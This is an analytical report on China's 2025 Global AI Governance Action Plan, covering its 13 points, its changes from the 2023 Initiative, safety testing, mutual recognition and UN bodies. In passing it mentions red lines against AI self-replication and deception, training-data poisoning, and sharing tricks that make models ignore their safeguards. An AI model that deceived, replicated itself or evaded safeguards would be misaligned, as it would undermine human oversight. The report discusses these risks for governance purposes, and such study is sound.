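# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

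## What is the Action Plan, and how does it differ from China's 2023 Initiative?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a 13-point document on how governments, companies and international bodies should develop and govern artificial intelligence together. A conference in Shanghai published it on 26 July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the same day. The points cover power supply, data centres, open-source software, datasets, technical standards, safety testing, the role of the United Nations and help for developing countries. China had already issued a shorter statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. Readers can understand much of the Action Plan by looking at what its drafters kept from the Initiative, what they dropped and what they added.

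### The conference and the premier's speech

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every year since 2018, is part trade fair and part political event. Nine Chinese ministries and agencies co-hosted the 2024 conference with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), and that year the organizers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to the title. Li Qiang, China's premier and second-ranked official, gave the opening speech in 2024 and again in 2025. He was the first official of that rank to attend, according to *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization that had staff at the conference. The 2025 opening drew more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's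 *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

Li made three proposals. *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN, summarizes them as wider access to AI, joint innovation and common governance. On access, Li offered to share China's experience and products with other countries, especially in the Global South (developing and emerging countries), to strengthen their own capacity. On innovation, he offered joint research and more open-source technology. The governance proposal was the least specific. *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called for a global framework and rules with broad consensus, but does not describe the content of the rules.

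Foreign reporters described a sharper speech than Chinese state media did. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW that draws on AFP and Reuters, reports that Li warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li also spoke of insufficient supplies of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States, which limits exports of advanced chips to China. The "exclusive game" warning does not appear in the CGTN and Xinhua accounts, and the government did not publish the full speech, so nobody can check the phrase against an official transcript.

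In the same speech, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organization. The proposal was separate from the Action Plan and does not appear in its 13 points. Concordia AI reported that official media named Shanghai as the organization's tentative seat and gave it goals that closely match Li's three proposals. At a ministerial meeting of more than 30 countries and international organizations during the conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. It was established a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

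### Status

It is not entirely clear who wrote the Action Plan. The text carries the conference's name, not a ministry's, and lists no signatories. In a column for Xinhua, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025), Tsinghua University professor Liang Zheng called it a joint release by China "with its international partners", but neither the text nor the Foreign Ministry's introduction to it identifies a partner.

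China has nonetheless treated the document as its own. The Foreign Ministry lists it among its official positions on AI, on a page called *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. On 30 July 2025 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it to the General Assembly; the UN's Spanish edition of the letter is Fu (2025), *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*. Circulation gives a text a UN document number and an audience, but it involves no vote and doesn't commit other governments to anything.

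The Action Plan is not binding. It calls on "all parties" to act, but it has no ratification procedure, penalties, budget or deadline, and it assigns no agency to carry it out. Its typical verbs are "encourage", "support" and "explore". Many sentences in the English version begin "We need to", which is firmer than the Chinese, where the same sentences usually begin with a verb and no subject. Concordia AI read the text as a strong signal of support for international safety measures but considered its practical impact uncertain, because it was issued in the conference's name and no government body had publicly taken charge of it.

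### Principles and the UN texts behind them

The document opens with six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and covers both preventing accidents and protecting against attack. The official English version translates it as "security" in the point on technical standards and "safety" in the point on risk management, so someone reading only the English would think these were two different subjects.

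The Action Plan presents itself as a way to deliver on two United Nations texts. The first, *The Pact for the Future* (2024), is a broad declaration on development, peace, science and the reform of global institutions, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024. The second, the Global Digital Compact, is a non-binding annex to the Pact on digital cooperation, including AI. In the Compact, the Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and point 11 of the Action Plan supports the early operation of both. The Assembly settled their terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) on 26 August 2025, a month after the Shanghai conference. Because the Assembly had decided to create both bodies ten months before the Action Plan, their creation is poor evidence of the Plan's influence.

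The opening paragraph describes AI differently in English and Chinese. In the official English, AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". In the Chinese original, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted from Xinhua as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), AI "can also be" such a good (也可以是造福人类的国际公共产品). Li said that day that AI "should become" one. The UN's Spanish translation follows the English.

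The difference between the Chinese and English wording matters because economists use "public good" for something that is open to everyone and that one person's use does not diminish. Advanced chips and privately held models do not fit that description, so the English statement that AI is a public good is not easy to defend, unlike the Chinese statement that it could be one. Anyone who quotes the English as proof that China already considers AI a public good is relying on the translator's wording.

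### The two Chinese texts compared

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and 11 unnumbered proposals.

Three steps connect the 2023 Initiative with the Action Plan. On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution on helping countries to build, use and govern AI themselves. China introduced the resolution, as JURIST confirmed in *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).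 Later that week, WAIC issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of ten actions for the Global South, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | No such clause; "safety and controllability" among the principles |
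| Military AI | Prudence and responsibility, especially from major countries | Absent |
| Terrorists and organized crime | Joint work against their misuse of AI | Absent; traceability of AI services against misuse in general |
| Disinformation and interference | Opposition to both | Absent; respect for sovereignty among the principles |
| Blocs and sanctions | Opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | Absent; a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
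| Risk management | Tiers and categories; testing by risk level | Tiers and categories; testing and evaluation |
| Open source | Public access to AI on open-source terms | Also shared platforms, security guidelines and compliance rules |
| Infrastructure and energy | AI as a tool against climate change | Also networks, computing power, clean electricity, and efficiency standards for AI itself |
| Data | Privacy, accuracy, non-discrimination | Also supply, through sharing platforms and joint datasets |
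| Public sector | Absent | Public services as early users of AI |
| United Nations | Discussions on a new institution to govern AI | Support for two bodies by name |

The tone has changed as much as the contents. Four sentences in the Initiative begin with "We oppose" or "We also oppose", and their targets include technological monopolies and interference in other countries' affairs. The Action Plan has no such sentences. The Initiative condemned "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats commonly use for sanctions and export controls. The Action Plan instead has only the mild, vague line about technology barriers.

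Liang presents the sequence as a move from consensus to implementation. The Action Plan's additions fit that description, since efficiency standards for energy and water, joint laboratories and shared datasets are concrete measures, and the Initiative had few such measures. The clauses that the two documents share fit it less well. The Foreign Ministry's 2023 text urged countries to "carry out" tiered management of AI risks, meaning stricter rules for riskier systems, while the 2025 text uses the verb "explore". The Action Plan is also more modest about global institutions. The Initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but neither of the two bodies in the Action Plan will have a governing role, since the panel writes scientific assessments and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion.

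### Reading the omissions

The surrounding record does not support the conclusion that China had lost interest in human control of AI or in restraint on its military use, although the table could give that impression.

The clauses disappeared in two stages. The Shanghai Declaration, the conference's 2024 text, already omitted those about rivalry between states, which covered military AI, exclusive groups and coercive measures. It kept the commitments against terrorist misuse and disinformation, and based the use of AI in governance on "human decision-making and supervision". The Action Plan of July 2025 also left out the clauses on criminals, manipulation and human supervision.

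China was addressing military AI elsewhere. In April 2025, three months before the Action Plan, its Foreign Ministry published a submission to the UN. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) repeats the 2023 call for prudence almost word for word. It goes further by urging countries not to seek "absolute military advantage through AI" and requiring that weapon systems stay under human control. In October 2025, the ministry published a statement that again asks for a "prudent and responsible approach" to military AI. The statement also cites UN resolutions, sponsored by China, that urge countries to lift "undue export control measures", so China still held the complaint behind the 2023 clause on coercive measures. Li's remarks about chips on the day the Action Plan was published also suggest this.

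China was still using the Initiative in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development as its contribution on AI (China, 2025). This is the main sign of continuity in China's position on terrorist misuse, but it is weaker than the evidence on military AI, because resubmitting an old document takes less thought than writing a new one.

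Much of the difference between the two documents comes from their different purposes. China circulated the Initiative at the UN through Zhang (2023), *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, under five agenda items, including international security, biological weapons and the criminal use of information technology. Fu filed the Action Plan under a single item, on the follow-up to UN conferences in the economic and social fields, and described it as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly has limited the panel and the Dialogue that came out of the Compact to the non-military domain, and the 2024 resolution on capacity building has the same limit. A clause on weapons would have been out of place in a document written for that setting. Clauses accusing unnamed countries of forming blocs would have made the Action Plan harder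 for other countries to endorse, though this is an inference that the drafters have not stated.

This explanation fits the omission of human control least well. The General Assembly included "robust human oversight" of AI systems in the Global Dialogue's list of subjects, so the drafters could have kept the 2023 clause without straying from the UN's agenda. Li said on the day, in terms at least as strong, that AI must remain a tool that humans control, however the technology changes. Concordia AI, whose staff heard the speech, reported the same point. The principle of "safety and controllability" partly covers human control, but it describes a quality of AI systems and doesn't specify who should control them. A government that wants to remind China of its position on human control can cite the Initiative or the premier's speech, but the Action Plan has no equivalent sentence.

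## What does it ask for on infrastructure, open source, data and standards?

The first nine of the Action Plan's 13 points are about building and using AI. Point 12 lists ways leading AI countries could help developing ones do the same. Points 1 to 3 are the most general. Point 1 invites everyone from governments to individual citizens to take part, and ties AI to the UN's 2030 development goals. Point 2 covers research, including international platforms for scientific cooperation. Point 3 lists fields where AI should spread, among them manufacturing, health care, farming and self-driving vehicles. Under Point 9, public bodies should be "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI, starting with services such as hospitals, schools and transport, and should regularly assess the safety of the systems they use.

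Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, describes the thinking behind these points as deployment-led. Widespread use produces data and practical knowledge, which improve the technology and encourage further use. On that view, power supply and datasets belong in a governance document because countries without them can't start this cycle.

### Computing power and energy

Point 4 calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power", meaning processors suited to AI. It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system", which the plan does not define.

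Such a standard would have to specify how sellers describe capacity. The usual measure, operations per second, means little unless the seller also states the numerical precision. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers typically performs about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Memory, energy use and the speed of the links between chips matter too. A government comparing a Chinese processor with an American one, or renting from two cloud companies, would want every figure measured the same way. It would also want its software to run on both, because a buyer whose programs run on only one maker's chips cannot easily change supplier.

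A domestic Chinese plan for linking computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, suggests what officials may have in mind. It calls for a fairly complete system of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, so that customers can find and use capacity across different owners, chip designs and regions. It aims for public computing power throughout China to be largely interconnected by 2028. A global version would be much harder, since no authority could order foreign cloud companies to join. Chinese chip makers would have an interest in rules that made their products interchangeable with those of Nvidia, the American market leader.

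Point 7 proposes joint standards for the energy and water that AI uses, along with low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. Data-centre operators already publish a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A site that draws 13 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of computers scores 1.3. The ratio doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so a standard for AI would also need a measure such as energy per thousand answers. The Action Plan doesn't specify any measure. Wu, who is broadly sympathetic to China's approach, considers the green pledges largely aspirational without transparent carbon accounting or independent verification.

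### Open source and the limit to "non-sensitive" resources

Point 5 calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable" platforms. The only specific resources it names for sharing are technical documentation and API documentation, which explains how one program can call another. It also mentions "basic resources", a phrase the plan doesn't define. These might include weights, the trained parameters that developers of open-weight models publish so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model.

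Point 5 also proposes a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The compliance system would presumably show developers what a licence permits and whether a model contains code or data that belongs to someone else. The safety guidelines might require platforms to scan uploads for malicious code. The Action Plan includes no draft of either and names no organisation to write them.

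The last sentence of the point supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". States have not agreed on what is sensitive, so each can decide for itself and later change its definition. On 16 October 2026, for example, two Chinese ministries proposed additions to the country's list of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad, or may sell only with a licence. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) from China's Ministry of Commerce, covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

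The draft is fairly lenient towards open source. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. The ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, as Xinhua reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an API, a website or an app, but installing one on computers abroad would generally count as an export and need a licence. The controls would therefore most affect a foreign government that wanted to run a closed Chinese model on its own machines, although the Action Plan's principle of respect for sovereignty would seem to favour that arrangement. The ministry also promised easier terms for capacity-building exports among members of WAICO, the cooperation organization that Li Qiang proposed in 2025.

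Even an automatic licence gives officials a chance to stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that they can already do this by legal or other means, and that they evidently did not consider recent open models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks the government has not settled how to balance openness and control, and that cyber threats to China's own interests could shift that balance. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China could class these models as sensitive and so impose such limits without contradicting point 5.

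### Data

Point 6 calls for the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", joint work on high-quality datasets, and exploration of a "global mechanism/platform for data sharing". "Lawful" and "orderly" limit "free", so data can flow freely only where national law allows it to leave the country.

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules that generally require companies to get a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Chinese law defines this as data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Companies also need an assessment to export personal information on more than a million people in a year, with a much lower threshold for sensitive details such as medical records. The rules relaxed earlier requirements and exempt many smaller transfers, and China can support point 6 in full without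 changing them.

Critics see a preference for state control in this wording. Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes in its collection of expert comments, *Reading between the lines*, that "secure" data flows in Chinese policy often mean state-controlled data. She expects the idea to appeal to many African governments and to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Digital rights organizations in Africa and Latin America are often more critical, because a government that controls citizens' data can use it for surveillance and repression. Her colleague Graham Brookie claims more broadly that China ultimately wants to replace the present international order with one centred on state control, but Point 6 alone is weak evidence for that.

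The case for data sovereignty, a country's authority over data from its own territory, starts from an economic worry. Yao et al. (2026) warn in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that developing countries may keep supplying data and buying finished products while others build the models and write the rules. A country that controls access to its health records or speech recordings can bargain for a share of the benefits.

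This argument is compatible with the critics'. Sovereignty can protect a country from foreign companies, but it does not protect citizens from their own government. Points 6 and 9 call for privacy protection, but neither limits what a state may collect or read.

### Standards

Point 8 supports the work of three international organizations that write technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states, though companies can join its technical work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), bring together national standards bodies, and many of the experts who draft their standards come from industry. These standards are voluntary until a law or a purchaser requires them, for example when a hospital or ministry makes an ISO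 standard a condition of a tender.

The Action Plan also calls for industry to write and revise standards faster, including those on security and ethics. Companies know the technology, and official committees can take years. But most firms that can spare engineers for long rounds of meetings are large and come from a handful of countries. Faster drafting led by industry could therefore leave poorer countries with less influence, contrary to point 8's aim of a more inclusive system.

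China is well placed in this process. Yao et al. report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, led work on ITU standards for foundation-model platforms and code generation. In the Atlantic Council's collection, Kenton Thibaut writes that China has quietly worked for years to build coalitions of developing countries in UN bodies.

### An illustration: a health ministry adopts a model

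Suppose a health ministry in a poorer country wants an AI assistant for rural nurses that works in a local language. The ministry decides to adapt an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which it can download for free.

Running the model first requires computing power. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to 4 bits per parameter reduces that to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, though the model may lose some accuracy. Serving thousands of nurses at once would require many more processors and reliable electricity. Point 4 of the plan supports helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", and point 12 encourages leading AI countries to collaborate on infrastructure.

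The ministry's engineers also need documentation, which point 5 covers, to adapt the model and connect it to clinic software. Language data is likely to be harder to find. The ministry would have to collect health leaflets, translated questions and perhaps recordings of consultations, then have nurses correct the model's answers. Points 6 and 12 both propose jointly built datasets, but neither specifies who would own them. Point 12 also proposes training programmes and joint laboratories for staff. Under point 9, the ministry would regularly assess the assistant's safety once it was in use.

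The Action Plan creates no fund for any of this. The ministry would have to pay from its own budget or find a donor, development bank or supplier to finance the project. Thibaut notes that Huawei has long offered governments packages called "AI in a Box", often with financial incentives and follow-up training. For a ministry with few engineers, such a package may be the quickest route, but it could tie the service to one company's equipment for years.

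Yao et al. describe a parallel case in Uganda, where a local team built Sunflower, a model covering 31 Ugandan languages, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. Its uses include health care. Because anyone can download Qwen 3, the team did not need an agreement between governments to get it.

### Announcements and delivered projects

China launched the International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative on the same day as the Action Plan. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes the initiative's aims as joint development, shared governance and respect for intellectual property, but lists no participants, projects or funding.

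Chinese officials use the name "AI Plus" both at home and abroad, so it is easy to misread. In point 2, it refers to applying AI in existing industries. It is also the name of a domestic policy from August 2025, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, that policy aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents within China by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, also from 2025, is the foreign counterpart. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, counted that initiative among China's contributions to global AI governance but gave no figures for it.

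On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued a fuller document, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The Chinese text, in the Beijing News' *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026), covers eight areas: data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety and ethics. Much of it repeats the 2025 document, including the open-source compliance system and safety guidelines, which apparently had still not been written.

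The 2026 plan makes some substantive changes. It supports sharing general-purpose large models themselves, and local innovation based on open models. It also proposes affordable computing services for developing countries. It replaces the "global mechanism/platform" for data with "trusted data spaces" (controlled environments for sharing data across borders) in selected fields only. It drops the joint energy and water standards, leaving a general commitment to low-carbon computing.

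In Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the plan "substantive implementation". That description is generous, because the plan has no budget, targets or deadlines. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a to-do list for WAICO, although the plan does not mention WAICO by name.

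Xi's speech that day did include numbers. The table lists his pledges and the 2026 plan alongside projects that Yao et al. report as delivered.

| Subject | Announced in July 2026 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places for developing countries in five years | One workshop in October 2025, with 38 participants from 21 countries |
| Weather warnings | The MAZU system for 30 countries in five years | In place in seven countries by April 2026; cloud-based use in more than 40 |
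| Regional cooperation centres | Six, including one each with the African Union and ASEAN | None listed among the six; a bilateral centre with Laos is at work |
| Computing power | Affordable services for developing countries | Commercial projects, such as Alibaba Cloud's second data centre in Dubai |
| Open models | Sharing of models, algorithms and tools | More than 400 Qwen models released and over a billion downloads by February 2026 |
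| Local-language models | Support for local work on open models | Sunflower in Uganda; LaoAI, a Lao-language model, in September 2025 |

This activity is real, but little of it can be traced to the Action Plan. Alibaba was releasing Qwen models well before July 2025, and LaoAI came out only two months after the Shanghai conference, so work on it had almost certainly begun earlier. The Dubai data centre is a business investment in a rich city. Yao and colleagues work at a Fudan University centre that China launched alongside the Action Plan, so they have reason to present the record favourably. They acknowledge that some projects have yet to prove effective in continued operation.

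The training pledge is modest for its audience. If the 5,000 places were spread evenly over five years and the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, each country would get seven or eight a year. The weather pledge is harder to judge because Xi did not define what counts as using MAZU. China had passed the target of 30 countries before he announced it if cloud-based use counts, but still had 23 countries to go as of April 2026 if the system has to be in place in the country itself.

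## What does it ask for on safety testing and international governance?

Point 10 of the Action Plan is about safety, and points 11 and 13 are about who should take part in governing AI. The most concrete safety proposal would let one country rely on another's safety tests. It is a short phrase in point 12, which lists ways to help developing countries.

### The measures in point 10

Point 10 of the Action Plan begins by calling for timely risk assessment. In practice, a developer lists the ways a system could cause harm, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and decides what to fix before release. The developer must repeat this whenever the system gains a new ability, such as running code or browsing the web. The plan calls for assessments to support a "widely recognized safety governance framework", but it does not specify who would have to recognize it.

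The Action Plan also calls on countries to "explore" categorized and tiered management. Categories sort systems by kind, such as medical advice or credit scoring, and tiers sort them by how much damage they could do. A translation app might need only a notice to users, while a system that helps run a power grid might need a licence and outside tests. Setting the boundary between tiers is the hard part because it determines which companies pay for testing. The Action Plan doesn't set one, whether by a system's use, the computing power used to train it or its capabilities.

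A testing and evaluation system would supply the evidence for placing a model in a tier. Its designers would have to decide how much testing is enough. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 1,000 independent test prompts, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (by rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users will type, and malicious users deliberately try prompts unlike those in the tests.

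Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations to find out why it gives the answers it does, might reveal some tendencies that such tests miss. The Action Plan calls for more investment in this research but does not specify an amount or a funder. It also calls for tighter security for training data, which attackers can corrupt to change how a model behaves.

Sharing threat information would resemble what security companies already do with software flaws. A developer that found a way to make its own model ignore its safeguards would warn other developers, since the same trick often works on several models. It would need to know whom to tell and trust the recipient not to use the trick. Rival governments would find this difficult because the trick could be used in an attack. Concordia AI lists "a global framework" for sharing such information among the plan's provisions,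 but under the weaker official English wording, countries would only "promote the sharing of information".

When prevention fails, someone needs the authority to withdraw a model or disconnect it from other systems. If the effects cross a border, officials in the other country need to know whom to call. The Action Plan doesn't define an emergency or propose national contact points. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and research centres at Oxford and Tsinghua ran a workshop on AI crisis coordination on the sidelines of the conference.

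The plan again says only to "explore" traceability, which means tracing an output back to the service, the model version and perhaps the user behind it. Providers can keep logs or embed hidden marks in what their models produce. Police could use these to find a fraudster who had cloned someone's voice, but also to find the author of a political leaflet, and the plan has no rule on who may see the logs. Traceability is also harder to achieve with open-source models, which the plan supports, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no log with the developer and can often remove the code that adds the mark.

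Point 10 does not name any catastrophic risk, although other people in Shanghai that week did. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework written with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication and deception by AI systems, among other dangers. A companion report evaluated 18 leading models against them. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned a conference session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In a separate statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable red lines for AI behavior.

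The drafters therefore could have used specific language from Chinese as well as foreign institutions. They may have avoided it because they were writing for a wide range of governments, many of them more worried about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. Just after the conference, Concordia AI judged the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear. The proposals do cover a wide range of measures, but "detailed" overstates their content, since most measures get a single clause.

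### Mutual recognition of safety tests

Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to help build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The health ministry in the nursing example could then rely on a foreign laboratory's report.

Governments already accept each other's security certificates for ordinary computer products such as firewalls. About 30 countries do so under the Common Criteria arrangement, which began in 1998. They use the same published standard and review each other's certification bodies, and a committee handles disagreements. But automatic recognition mostly covers the less demanding levels of testing, and members may decline a certificate where their own law requires it.

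A similar system for AI would need agreed tests, access to the models, testers whom both sides trust, and a rule for settling disputes. The Action Plan provides very little of this.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What the Action Plan supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests | A pass has to mean the same thing in both countries | General calls for a testing system and faster standards; no test or pass mark |
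| Access to the model | Testers may need the weights, or a version without safeguards | Sharing of technical and API documentation; nothing on access for testers |
| Trusted testers | The accepting country relies on work it did not see | No laboratories, accreditation or inspections |
| Rule for disputes | Two laboratories can reach opposite results | Nothing |

Testers' access to models may be the hardest issue to negotiate. Testing only the public version of a model shows how well its filters work, but testers need deeper access to learn what the model could do without them. This information matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Companies worry that such access would leak trade secrets, and governments might also fear that a foreign laboratory would hide a weakness it found and exploit it later.

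The China AI Safety and Development Association could do the testing, or at least coordinate it. Launched in February 2025, it is a coalition of leading institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI reports that an official from the state planning agency publicly confirmed the association's government backing for the first time at the 2025 conference. That backing makes the association easier for foreign governments to deal with, but a buyer abroad might doubt that it would fail a leading Chinese model. An American institute that tested American models would face the same doubt.

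The plan lists mutual recognition among its measures to help developing countries, but many of these countries have no laboratory able to test a large model. Recognition would therefore be mostly one-way at first, and an importing country would be accepting the exporter's assessment of the exporter's own product. Yao et al. argue that cooperation should build lasting local capacity, including safety evaluation tools. Countries with such tools could at least spot-check the results they accepted.

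### Chinese safety measures since the plan

China's domestic policy on safety is more developed than point 10. In September 2025 it issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document. According to Yao et al., the new version refines the classification of risks, the technical measures against them and the guidelines for applying the framework. China has therefore begun to develop at home the kind of tiered management that the Action Plan only asks others to explore. Their description is brief and approving, though, and contains no evidence of how companies have responded.

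CAICT and an industry alliance also promote a set of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024. By the July 2025 conference, 22 had signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE, which were among the new signatories. The signatories promise to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The 2025 version adds promises to take part in international exchanges on identifying and reducing risk and to strengthen assessment of misuse in high-risk settings. It does not define "frontier" risks, and it drops an earlier mention of AI agents and robots. Concordia AI found the published examples of company practice too generic to show much about what any one firm does.

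China's main new international document is an action plan on AI ethics, released at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists among its subjects ethical governance throughout a system's life, tiered risk control and rules that can adapt quickly. The plan also encourages developers to release open-source tools for explainability, privacy protection and bias reduction. Much of this repeats point 10.

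Unlike the Action Plan, the ethics plan is backed by a specific agency. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided its release and has pledged to work with international organizations to carry it out. Other countries may act "in light of their national conditions", so the ministry can promote the plan but cannot require anyone to follow it.

### The United Nations as "main channel"

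Under point 11, countries should treat the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Yao et al. note that the leaders of BRICS and of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, have also endorsed a central role for the UN.

The point backs two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which resolution 79/325 established in August 2025. Both began work within a year. The panel has 40 expert members and does not test or license models. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review by the registry for Germany's .de internet addresses, describes the panel's first report, a 50-page survey published on 1 July 2026. The report was overseen by the panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist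 Maria Ressa, and covers subjects from health and education to security and human rights. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may receive it too late, because AI develops faster than researchers can study it.

This is also a difficulty for point 10, because timely risk assessment requires somebody to test new models soon after developers build them, or earlier. A panel that reports about once a year can show governments where the evidence is limited, but it can't warn them about a particular release.

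Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, especially where children are concerned. A central demand was that humans keep the final decision in critical areas such as policing, health care and military uses. Military uses were outside the Dialogue's mandate, but the demand resembled the human-control clause in China's 2023 Initiative.

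Yao et al. see global governance moving from scattered efforts towards a structure centred on the UN. The Geneva meeting only partly supports this. Participants complained that there were too many separate forums and asked for a "dialogue of dialogues" to connect them. DENIC reports that the US government rejects the UN Dialogue. Several of the world's leading AI developers are American, so even a broad consensus on testing in the Dialogue might not include the government best placed to make those companies comply.

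UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked for more than the two bodies can deliver. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Action Plan supports a "widely recognized" safety framework but not independent oversight, so China could welcome the framework and resist the oversight without contradicting the plan. The panel's next report is due in April 2027, and the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May, about halfway through the year Guterres proposed.

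### Point 13 and the new organization in Shanghai

Point 13 promises an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", meaning one in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside states. It encourages AI companies from different countries to learn from one another, and think tanks to set up platforms where researchers, developers and officials can talk. It gives companies and researchers no formal say in decisions. It does not mention civil society groups, although point 1 invites "social organizations" and individual citizens to participate in AI development. According to DENIC, a global AI commission that the UN's telecommunications agency announced in July 2026 also has no civil society representatives, though it includes senior figures from Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic.

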